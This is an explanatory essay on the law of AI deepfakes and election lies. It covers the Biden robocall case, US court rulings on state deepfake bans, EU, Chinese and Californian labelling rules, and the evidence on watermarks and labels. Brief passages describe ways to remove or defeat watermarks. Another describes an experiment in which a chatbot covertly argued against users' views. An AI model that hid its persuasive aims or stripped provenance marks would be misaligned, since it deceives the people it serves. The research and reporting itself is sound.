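On the morning of January 20, 2024, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. About 75 minutes later, the magician sent back two recordings in Biden's voice, made with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. He was paid $150. The script used "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, and told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", although people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

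The next evening, two days before the primary, a calling company hired by Kramer placed 9,581 calls with the recording. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he had the calls display the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, which he found in a campaign finance filing. The former chair was helping to run a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot, and spent that evening and the next day dealing with the confusion. (The FCC is the Federal Communications Commission.)

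An industry group traced some of the calls to the carrier Lingo Telecom, and company records led to Kramer. He had told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call, meaning one that displays a false number. Kramer admitted his role in February, after the magician had spoken to the press. He was therefore much easier to reach than most scammers who use cloned voices from abroad.

| Proceeding | Legal basis | Result |
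|---|---|---|
| **FCC against Kramer** | Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
| **FCC against Lingo Telecom** | FCC rules on authenticating callers' numbers | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
| **New Hampshire against Kramer** | State crimes of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 counts, June 2025 |
| **Three voters and the League of Women Voters against Kramer** | Voting Rights Act, Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws on political messages | Default judgment, 2025: $7,500 for each voter and a nationwide injunction |

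Kramer does not seem to have paid the $6 million fine. He has told reporters that he won't, according to The Center Square, a news service. The FCC can refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, which would then have to sue him to collect it. The three voters won judgments totaling $22,500, and they may have trouble collecting that too.

Lingo, a licensed business that needs to stay on good terms with its regulator, settled within seven months of the calls. The FCC had first sought $2 million. WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024) reports that Lingo also agreed to verify more thoroughly the information its customers provide. The company had earlier complained that the FCC was imposing new rules retroactively. As with scams, the government had more success against the company that carried the calls than against the person who planned them.

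These results are weaker evidence for general law than they appear. Kramer gave the FCC no substantive response to the proposed fine, and the League of Women Voters notes that he never appeared in the civil case, so he did not test either legal theory. He did contest the criminal charges, and a jury acquitted him. He had faced 11 felony counts, each with a maximum of seven years in prison, and 11 lesser ones. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* reports his testimony that he meant the calls as a warning about AI. He also argued that they did no harm because Biden was not on the ballot. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say whether either argument persuaded this one.

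### What made the call illegal

The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids displaying a misleading number with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC acknowledged that a violation does not depend on what the caller says, but it used the content of the recording as evidence of Kramer's intent.

To find an intent to defraud, the agency used most of the traditional definition of fraud: a knowingly false statement about something material, made in order to deceive. It did not have to show that any voter had believed the message and stayed home. Its reading of fraud is also broader than the one in wire fraud cases, because it covers Kramer's attempt to deprive people of a vote rather than money. The agency separately found that he intended to harm the former party chair, whose phone he expected voters to flood with calls.

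The FCC started with $1,000 per spoofed call, doubled that because the conduct was egregious, and multiplied it by the 3,000 calls it had verified, for a fine of $6 million. If it had verified all 9,581 calls, the same formula would have produced about $19 million. The law allowed up to $14,067 a call. A higher fine would have made little difference if Kramer was not going to pay it.

The laws that applied to the robocall depended mostly on how Kramer delivered it and what it said about voting. If he had displayed his own number, the Truth in Caller ID Act would not have applied, but the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 would still have restricted the calls because they used a recording. If he had posted the recording on social media instead, neither telephone law would have applied, but New Hampshire could still have charged him with trying to deter people from voting by deception.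 If the fake Biden had also said nothing about voting and only admitted that his economic policy was a failure, the state could not have brought that charge either, and very little law would have covered the recording, even though it was just as fake.

On February 8, 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled that the 1991 Act's restrictions on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. The ruling made little difference in Kramer's case, since his message was prerecorded. It matters more for AI agents that generate replies during a call, because a company could otherwise have argued that such speech was neither prerecorded nor artificial in the sense Congress meant.

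In the invented case of the investment course, the retired teacher could sue the firm under the 1991 Act because its AI agent phoned her without her consent. She could claim $500 for the call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful, without proving that the agent had lied. But in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) the Supreme Court held that trial judges in such lawsuits need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. They will probably still agree with the FCC that the Act covers cloned voices, because a cloned voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

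### Why most political lies are lawful

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he was a retired marine who had been awarded the Medal of Honor. He had never served, and prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Act violated the First Amendment.

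Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the six, rejected the idea that false statements are unprotected just because they are false. He feared that the government could otherwise list subjects on which it would punish lies. He also thought people could counter a lie like Alvarez's with the truth, for instance through a public database of medal winners.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, preferred a less demanding test but reached the same result. He pointed out that laws against lying usually require proof of a specific harm. Fraud law, for example, requires a scheme to get something from the victim, and defamation law protects a particular person's reputation. He considered political lies especially difficult because they are more likely than most lies to change what people do, but prosecuting them during a campaign could change the election result.

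Under *Alvarez*, general law can therefore do little about an ordinary political lie. Politicians can sue for defamation, but they have to prove actual malice, and the election will probably be over before the case is decided. Legislatures tried to punish campaign lies long before AI could clone a voice, but courts often blocked the laws. In 2014, for instance, a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false claims about ballot measures.

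Lies about how to vote are an exception. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Kramer's suggestion that people had to save their vote probably falls under this exception.

Supporters of tougher deepfake rules can argue that a convincing fake is worse than Alvarez's boast. His listeners knew they had only his word for it, whereas a cloned voice is counterfeit evidence, more like a forged letter. This is a good reason to treat deepfakes differently from other lies, but it doesn't justify banning every realistic fake, because satirists use the same software and many of their jokes depend on a good likeness.

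### California's ban and the Harris parody

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody. Elon Musk shared it on X, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal. Newsom signed two bills about election deepfakes on September 17, and Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

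The first bill, AB 2839, applied to people who made or shared deepfakes. It covered digitally created or altered media that would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record. A fake of a candidate was unlawful if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Fakes about election officials or voting machines were unlawful if they were likely to falsely undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received the fake could sue for damages.

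Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked the law after 15 days. In August 2025, he permanently barred its enforcement in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Both sides agreed that at least strict scrutiny applied, which required California to show that the law was the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.

He found that AB 2839 discriminated in several ways. It singled out speech about elections and candidates. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, so a fake clip of a candidate rescuing a drowning child would have been lawful. It also gave candidates and broadcasters easier rules than ordinary people.

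California compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez replied that AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm, while those laws generally require actual injury. It also let almost anyone sue, whereas only the person whose reputation was harmed can bring a defamation claim.

He agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections from deepfakes, and mentioned the New Hampshire calls as an example. But he thought the state had ignored less restrictive ways of protecting them. It could have:

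- relied on existing law, such as defamation, copyright and privacy;
- banned only falsehoods that actually interfere with voting, or false statements about when, where and how to vote;
- allowed only the candidates who suffered harm to sue;
- paid for public education, or relied on fact-checking tools such as X's Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts.

California's expert said deepfakes spread too fast for the government to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert answered that fact-checking tools were already working at scale. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs largely because California had to prove that the alternatives would fail and had not tried them.

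This is the least convincing part of his ruling. The reasons that make general law weak against political lies also make existing law a poor substitute. Fact-checking doesn't help much if someone releases a fake the night before the election, but a lawsuit under AB 2839 would hardly have stopped that fake in time either. The law would mainly have deterred people beforehand, and it would probably have deterred comedians with known names and addresses more than anonymous liars.

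The objection about viewpoint is stronger. A legislature could easily meet it by banning flattering fakes too, but the law would then cover even more speech, and a court might strike it down as too broad.

### Labels that kill the joke

California argued that AB 2839 did not threaten Kohls, because it allowed parody if the creator added a label. The label had to say that someone had manipulated the video for satire or parody, in letters at least as large as any others on the screen. Mendez found that the label would often fill the whole screen. He wrote that it "would kill the joke" and treated it as compelled speech, because the state was dictating words to a comedian.

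The state offered to drop the rule about the size of the letters, but Mendez was not persuaded. Keeping only the labelling provisions would have required satirists, but not people who meant to deceive voters, to label their fakes.

His reasoning does not rule out all labels. A small mark in the corner of a video would burden its maker much less, and labels required from AI developers raise different questions. California also had a separate law that required candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements, and it remained in place after the first ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

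Mendez also held that AB 2839 was too vague, because a person can often tell whether a video is fake but not whether it will harm a candidate's prospects. His example was a fake in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might please the candidate's supporters and repel everyone else. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video. This was damaging because the governor had used the same video to explain why the state needed the law.

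The final order protects only the people who sued and binds only California's officials, so in theory a voter could still sue another satirist under AB 2839. But the judge could consult Mendez's opinion, and the voter would probably lose.

### Section 230 and the duty to take fakes down

Like Australia's rules on scams, California's second law, AB 2655, put duties on platforms. It covered those with at least a million users in the state. According to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), a platform had to let people report election deepfakes and respond to each report within 36 hours. It had to remove certain fakes within 72 hours and label others. Candidates and officials who disagreed with its decision could ask a court to order the platform to comply.

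X and Rumble, a video platform, challenged the law under Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. This federal statute also displaces state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call preemption. On August 5, 2025 Mendez ruled for the platforms. Under the test that he applied, Section 230 defeats a claim if:

1. the defendant provides an interactive computer service, such as a website where people post;
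2. the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker;
3. someone else provided the information.

Nobody disputed the first and third points. On the second, Mendez reasoned that publishers decide what to take down, so a company punished for leaving a video up is punished as a publisher. He compared adding a label to editing. The duty to accept reports also failed, because it existed to support the other two duties. He also relied on a separate part of Section 230 that protects companies that provide tools for filtering objectionable material.

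He also worried about the practical effects. At least 866 people counted as candidates in the 2026 elections, and the law also covered elected officials, of whom there may be hundreds of thousands nationwide. A platform can't know everything each of them has or hasn't said. If it could be penalized for leaving up a fake but not for deleting a genuine clip, it would delete too much.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on September 19, 2025. Its arguments, as X describes them, are that:

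- AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial discretion, so it does not treat them as publishers;
- platforms only have to respond to reports, not monitor everything that users post;
- a platform that broke the law would be liable for ignoring a statute, not for a publishing decision.

The argument about discretion oddly implies that a state could avoid Section 230 by making its orders to platforms stricter. The argument about ignoring a statute is too broad, since anyone who breaks any statute has failed in a statutory duty. California's point about monitoring is more reasonable, because reviewing a reported video is easier than searching for every fake. But X replies that earlier Ninth Circuit decisions protect a platform's choice to leave a post up, whether or not it has to monitor.

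The appeal concerns only AB 2655. The other plaintiffs' brief, Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), asks the court to strike the law down under the First Amendment as well, a question Mendez did not reach. Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit does not seem to have ruled since. Even if California wins on Section 230, it will still have to defend AB 2655 under the First Amendment. California's chances there look poor, because the law defines deceptive content almost exactly as AB 2839 did.

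Section 230 limits the states, but Congress can make exceptions to it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. A similar federal law for election deepfakes would avoid the Section 230 problem but not the First Amendment one.

Instead of regulating the platform, a state could regulate the company whose AI generated the fake, as Minnesota did with nudification. Section 230 would probably be less of an obstacle to such a law. But a ban on generating realistic fakes of politicians would cover a lot of satire and would be much harder to defend than a ban on fake nudes.

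### Minnesota's law, still in force

A 2023 Minnesota law makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake of a person without their consent in the period before an election, in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator.

The trial judge found that Kohls lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the case, because nobody could reasonably mistake his labelled parodies for real recordings. In California, Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real. A satirist can therefore have a better chance of defeating these laws if his work fools some people than if it is obviously a joke.

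In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit let Minnesota keep enforcing its ban. The court held that Franson had standing, according to Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026). But Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, and the judges thought someone facing an urgent threat would have acted sooner.

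The Eighth Circuit did not decide whether the ban is constitutional. When it does, its own 2014 ruling against Minnesota's older law on campaign lies will make the ban harder for the state to defend. Minnesota can respond that the deepfake law requires intent, covers only realistic fakes, and does not let every viewer sue.

Judges elsewhere have mostly agreed with Mendez. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's Act 191, which, like AB 2839, banned deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects.

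A 2025 Montana law applied to deceptive AI content in the last 60 days before an election. Dan Bartel, a former state senator, sent out campaign material with AI images of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026). His opponents complained to the state's election regulator. The day before a court hearing in August 2026, the regulator conceded that the images were protected satire, according to Bartel's lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*). In September the judge found that the law violates the First Amendment (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

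The Montana case supports Mendez's fear that people would use such laws against their political opponents. Bartel had to go to federal court before he could freely send his mailers.

| Law | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **California AB 2839** | Struck down, August 2025 | First Amendment; vagueness |
| **California AB 2655** | Struck down, August 2025; on appeal | Section 230 |
| **Hawaii Act 191** | Struck down, January 2026 | First and Fourteenth Amendments |
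| **Montana's 2025 law** | Judge ruled against it, September 2026 | First Amendment |
| **Minnesota's 2023 law** | Injunction refused, February 2026 | The challenger waited too long |

Candidates in the 2026 midterm elections therefore faced very different rules from state to state. In September Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer at Covington, noted that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states (*What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*). He advised campaigns and AI developers to also consider the risks from older rules written for other problems, like those used against Kramer.

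A legislature that followed Mendez's suggestions could probably write a law that would survive a court challenge. The law might ban knowingly false statements about the date, place or method of voting, and let election officials sue quickly to stop them. It would not need to mention AI, because a leaflet with the wrong election date keeps people from voting as effectively as a cloned voice. Some states already forbid both.

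### Countries with different speech law

British general law bans some lies that American law has to allow. The Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election, unless the publisher had reasonable grounds to believe it. In 2010 a court removed Phil Woolas from Parliament over lies about his opponent in leaflets. The Act would probably cover a fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe, but not one of her promising to raise taxes, because that concerns her politics.

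Singapore passed an AI-specific rule in 2024. During an election campaign, nobody may publish online election advertising that contains a realistic digital fake of a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. The ban applies whether the fake helps or hurts the candidate, so it avoids the bias that Mendez found in AB 2839. An official can order people to take the material down, and a social media company that refuses can be fined up to S$1 million.

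This is much faster than an American lawsuit, so a fake released the night before the vote might disappear in time. But it requires voters to trust a government official to decide, during a campaign, which recordings are real. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959. An official who wrongly removed a genuine recording of a minister could do more damage to an election than most deepfakes.

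## Compulsory labels on AI-generated content

A government can also leave fakes legal but require people to label them. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required labels on a wide range of AI-generated content, true or false. A federal judge rejected California's compulsory label on election parodies, but the EU gives satirists an easier rule.

### What developers must do

Article 50(1) covers AI systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots and telephone agents. The developer must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the first interaction. In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission accepts a spoken sentence such as "This is an AI-powered assistant" at the start of a phone call. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough.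 The Commission expects reminders in riskier conversations, such as those about financial advice or with elderly people. If someone asks whether the system is human, the answer must be truthful. An agent that makes bookings or purchases must also disclose whom it is acting for.

The developer can skip the notice if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. It would cover a coding assistant sold only to professional programmers, but not a helpdesk chatbot, because some customers may think they are typing to an employee.

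This duty could help against fraud because it binds someone other than the swindler. In the invented case of the investment course, the maker of the telephone agent would have had to build in the announcement, so the retired teacher would have heard the presenter's voice say it was a machine. Some victims would then have hung up. But the firm could have assembled its own agent from free components. The Commission exempts suppliers of free components that don't form a complete AI system, so the duty would have fallen on the firm, which would have ignored it.

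Article 50(2) requires developers to mark the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate. Software must be able to read the marks, and the developer must give people a way to check for them. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

Developers don't have to mark standard edits, such as spelling corrections, red-eye removal or translations. They must mark summaries, as well as photographs whose meaning the software has changed by removing a person. Computer code and very short outputs such as captions are exempt.

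The Act requires developers to inform people of the detection result no later than their first exposure to the content. The Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone opens the detection tool to check where the content came from. Otherwise developers could hardly comply, since they don't control where an image ends up. But under this interpretation, people who aren't already suspicious learn nothing from the marks alone.

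### What deployers must do

Under Article 50(4), a deployer must label a deepfake as artificial in a way people can see or hear without special software, so the developer's hidden mark is not enough.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" broadly to cover things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic person invented by the software can count, but a flying sphinx does not. Content can qualify even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. If a hotel generates a picture of its beach with finer sand than the real beach has, it probably has to label the picture. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it may eventually prefer a narrower reading.

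For works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the deployer must still disclose the deepfake but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission applies this exception strictly, requiring the ordinary label if a video both informs and entertains.

Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or health. The label is not required if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility. A spell-check does not count as a review. A newspaper whose editor checks an AI-written summary of a council decision needs no label, but a website that posts such summaries without reading them does. The rule does not cover ordinary product descriptions, and it probably does not cover fake hotel reviews.

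(Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits, which has little to do with deception. There are also exceptions for police work throughout the Article.)

The largest gap is for private individuals. The European Commission's examples of exempt use include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media, so the stranger with the vaccine clip would have no duty to label it, even if a million people heard it. He would become a deployer if he regularly made money from such posts, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

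Article 50 does not bind platforms that only host what others post, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. The largest platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, to reduce systemic risks such as election disinformation. The Act lists prominent marking of realistic fakes as one way to do this.

### The dates, the fines and the code of practice

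In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Its only extension for Article 50 gave developers whose generative systems were on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to start marking. That period has just ended, so all of these duties now apply. Nobody has to go back and label images or recordings made before August 2, but text written before that date and published after it needs a label if it falls under the rule.

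National authorities do most of the enforcement. They can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, including startups, the limit is the lower of the two, so a startup with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which the Commission published on June 10, 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate. As with the code for general-purpose models, companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are good enough. By November 18 the code had 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for developers and 219 the section for deployers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well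 as Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania, though scam call centres have probably not signed.

Developers that sign the code will usually mark content in at least two ways, because no single method is reliable enough. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes these as signed metadata, where the file format allows it, and an invisible watermark. These developers also promise to preserve existing marks when someone feeds marked content into their systems, and to give the public a way to detect the marks they add themselves. Deployers that sign promise to place labels where people will notice them under normal conditions, as Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

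### China and California

China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in 2025, moving the start date to August 2, 2026, the same day Article 50 of the EU AI Act takes effect.

| | Who has duties | What they must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | Developers and professional deployers | Developers put hidden marks in audio, images, video and text. Deployers visibly or audibly label deepfakes and some public-interest text. | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
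| **China** | AI services, platforms and people who post AI content | Services add metadata to files, and visible or audible labels where content could mislead. Users declare AI content when they post it, and platforms check and label it. | No fines of its own; authorities punish violations under other laws |
| **California** | Developers with more than a million monthly users, and large platforms from January 1, 2027 | Developers put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and offer users a visible label. Platforms must show users the origin data they find. | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

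China's rules cover private individuals and platforms, the two main gaps in the EU's rules. A Chinese platform that finds an AI mark in a file's metadata must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the user declares that AI was involved, it says that the content may be AI-generated. If it has neither but detects traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated content. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty. However, the metadata also identifies the service that generated the file, which gives a government that censors political speech another tool for tracing that speech.

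California's law lets users decide whether to add a visible label, and it doesn't cover text. Its most useful provision may be the duty on platforms, which also bars them from knowingly removing certain data about a file's origin.

### From the image generator to the feed

Suppose a travel agency asks an image generator for a picture of a hotel beach and posts it as an advertisement.

1. **The generator adds a watermark.** It changes many of the pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that the developer's detector can recognise.
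2. **It writes and signs the metadata.** The file now contains a statement that the picture is AI-generated, along with a hash, a short code calculated from the picture's data. The developer signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public certificate can check who signed it and whether the picture has changed since.
3. **The agency adds a visible label.** It might put one of the EU's optional icons in a corner.
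4. **The platform reads the file and makes new copies.** It can use the metadata to add a label of its own. It then usually compresses the picture for phones, so the copies no longer match the hash, and many platforms discard the metadata at this stage.
5. **Someone takes a screenshot and posts it elsewhere.** The screenshot is a new file without the original metadata, and cropping may remove the visible label. The watermark often survives because it is in the pixels.
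6. **A suspicious viewer checks the picture.** The viewer may have to try one company's detector after another.

C2PA is the main standard for signed metadata. The news standards body IPTC, whose analysis appears in CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), considers it the only technology that meets the code's criteria. Developers that sign the code have until February 2, 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example by indicating in the file which detector to use.

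Metadata is very hard to forge but easy to lose. A watermark is harder to lose by accident, but someone determined can often remove it. The attack in *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) works without knowing how a watermark was made, and it reduced the detection rate of the most robust scheme tested to 43%. Watermarks in downloadable models are even weaker. Users of Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, could switch off its watermark by deleting a line of code.

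Text is harder to mark than pictures, because plain text can't carry metadata and its words leave little room for hidden changes. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed a method that uses tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. Before each token, the software randomly puts part of the vocabulary on a "green" list, and the model then favours green tokens. A detector that knows how the lists were made counts the green tokens.

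If half the vocabulary is green at each token, a person writing 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. Suppose the detector flags any text in which at least 70% of the tokens are green. The person would need to use 140 green tokens to be flagged, which is more than five standard deviations above the average and has a chance of less than one in ten million. In a text of 20 tokens, 14 green ones are enough, and about one human text in 17 has that many.

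The code exempts text under 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, from watermarking. Many hotel reviews and phishing emails are shorter than that. Having another program rewrite a longer text can also weaken its watermark.

### How much do platforms label?

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported on an audit in which it published 516 AI-generated posts on several large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. Pinterest did best but labelled only a little over half. Google and Meta failed to label some content made with their own AI tools.

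The Washington Post ran a smaller test the same month. Its reporters made a fake video with OpenAI's video generator Sora, which attaches signed metadata, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see it.

One video is weak evidence, but labelling failed where it should have been easiest, since the file contained a standard, signed statement that AI had made it. Both tests took place before Article 50 applied, so they cannot show whether the law has helped. Repeating them might show little change, because the EU's new duties fall on developers and deployers and leave platforms' obligations largely unchanged. California's duty on platforms, which starts in January, is more likely to improve the results.

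### Do labels change what people believe?

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Participants judged claims paired with human-made images, labeled AI images or unlabeled AI images. Labeling an AI image made participants less likely to believe the claim it accompanied, whether the claim was true or false.

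The researchers found another side effect that may be worse. When some images had AI labels, people were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. They seem to have treated the absence of a label as a sign of honesty. Unlabelled AI fakes would presumably gain credibility too, because viewers cannot distinguish a good one from a human-made photograph. This could be a serious problem if platforms miss 70% of AI posts, as they did in Indicator's audit.

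Labels have much less effect on how persuasive an argument is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

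These results are compatible. People believe a photograph largely because they think a camera recorded what it shows, and an AI label removes that reason. But an argument for paying student athletes is equally sound whether a person or a machine wrote it.

A warning may not undo the impression a deepfake video leaves. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 people in all. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some were warned beforehand that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but many people still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

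In November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published "Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views", an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

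The 21-fold difference in persuasion does not isolate the effect of disclosure, because the two groups heard different amounts and kinds of argument. The open conversation was devoted to the policy, while the covert chatbot could address it only when the subject came up. To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to give both groups the same arguments and tell only one about the chatbot's aim.

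Participants in both cases presumably also knew they were talking to a chatbot. The covert chatbot hid its aim, which the notice under Article 50(1) doesn't cover. The experiment is still good evidence that people can be persuaded even when they know they are dealing with a persuasive machine. Its results on slow, hidden persuasion are also reassuring, but it covered only one kind of issue, and a single point could decide a close election.

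### What labels do about each harm

Compulsory labels are least effective against fraud, because scammers will not use them. Honest businesses will mostly comply, and if the public gets used to seeing labels on AI-generated content, an unlabelled scam may look more trustworthy than before.

The hidden marks are more promising because a scammer may not bother to remove them. A platform could scan advertisements for watermarks and hold any that combine an AI-generated celebrity with an investment offer until someone has checked them. That would stop careless scammers who use mainstream tools. But Article 50 only requires developers to make such a check possible, and the platform would still need a reason to run it.

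An accurate AI label does not make a claim about a product true. If the hotel labels its picture as AI-generated, a traveller may still believe that the beach is sandy and book a room beside a car park. The Commission accepts that a label doesn't make unlawful content lawful, so the ban on misleading advertising is still needed to deal with such pictures.

Telling DoNotPay's customers that they were dealing with an AI would not have helped them, because the company already advertised its product as a robot lawyer. Jake Moffatt presumably knew he was using a chatbot when he consulted Air Canada's, but he needed to know that its information about refunds was wrong.

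Labels are more useful against misinformation, particularly fabricated images and recordings, whose effect depends on people thinking they are real. But the people most likely to post these out of malice or for fun are often private individuals, whom Article 50 exempts. The rule applies mainly to media companies, advertisers, public bodies and professional campaigners.

Some of their labels will do harm. The Commission gives an AI-generated storm warning on a weather service's social media profile as an example of text that needs a label. If people react to that label as they did to labels on images in the 2025 survey, a few more of them will ignore a warning about a real storm. The weather service can avoid the label by having a forecaster check the warning, and encouraging such checks is probably the best effect the rule could have.

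Steve Kramer, who commissioned the Biden robocall, was a professional consultant, so a law like Article 50 would have required him to disclose that the voice was artificial. He would probably not have complied, because disclosure would have defeated the purpose of the call. The voice-cloning company would have had to mark the recording, but people who got the call could not have checked for a watermark as they listened. If the watermark had survived the phone line, a reporter with a copy could have confirmed within minutes, two days before the primary, that the recording was fake.

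## When consumer law is used to govern how a model is built: the FTC's accuracy proposal

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a developer could be deceiving its customers if it secretly steered its model towards an aim they did not expect, such as a political one. Labeling an answer as AI-generated would not disclose such an aim. The agency relied on Section 5, which applies to nearly every business, but the proposal would affect how companies train their models, much as an AI-specific rule might.

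The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August 2026, according to its Federal Register entry, which gave no effective date. Even a final version would only tell companies how the FTC interprets Section 5. It would not be binding law, and the agency would still have to prove each case.

### From a promise of accuracy to a rule about training

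The FTC's argument runs roughly as follows, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026):

1. AI companies tell customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to give the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Customers therefore reasonably expect answers that no hidden ideological aim has distorted.
3. A company that steers its system towards an aim that users did not request and would not expect may be misleading them.
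4. The company's motive is irrelevant, so it cannot defend itself by saying that it was trying to comply with a state law.
5. It can avoid liability by telling customers clearly what its system aims for.

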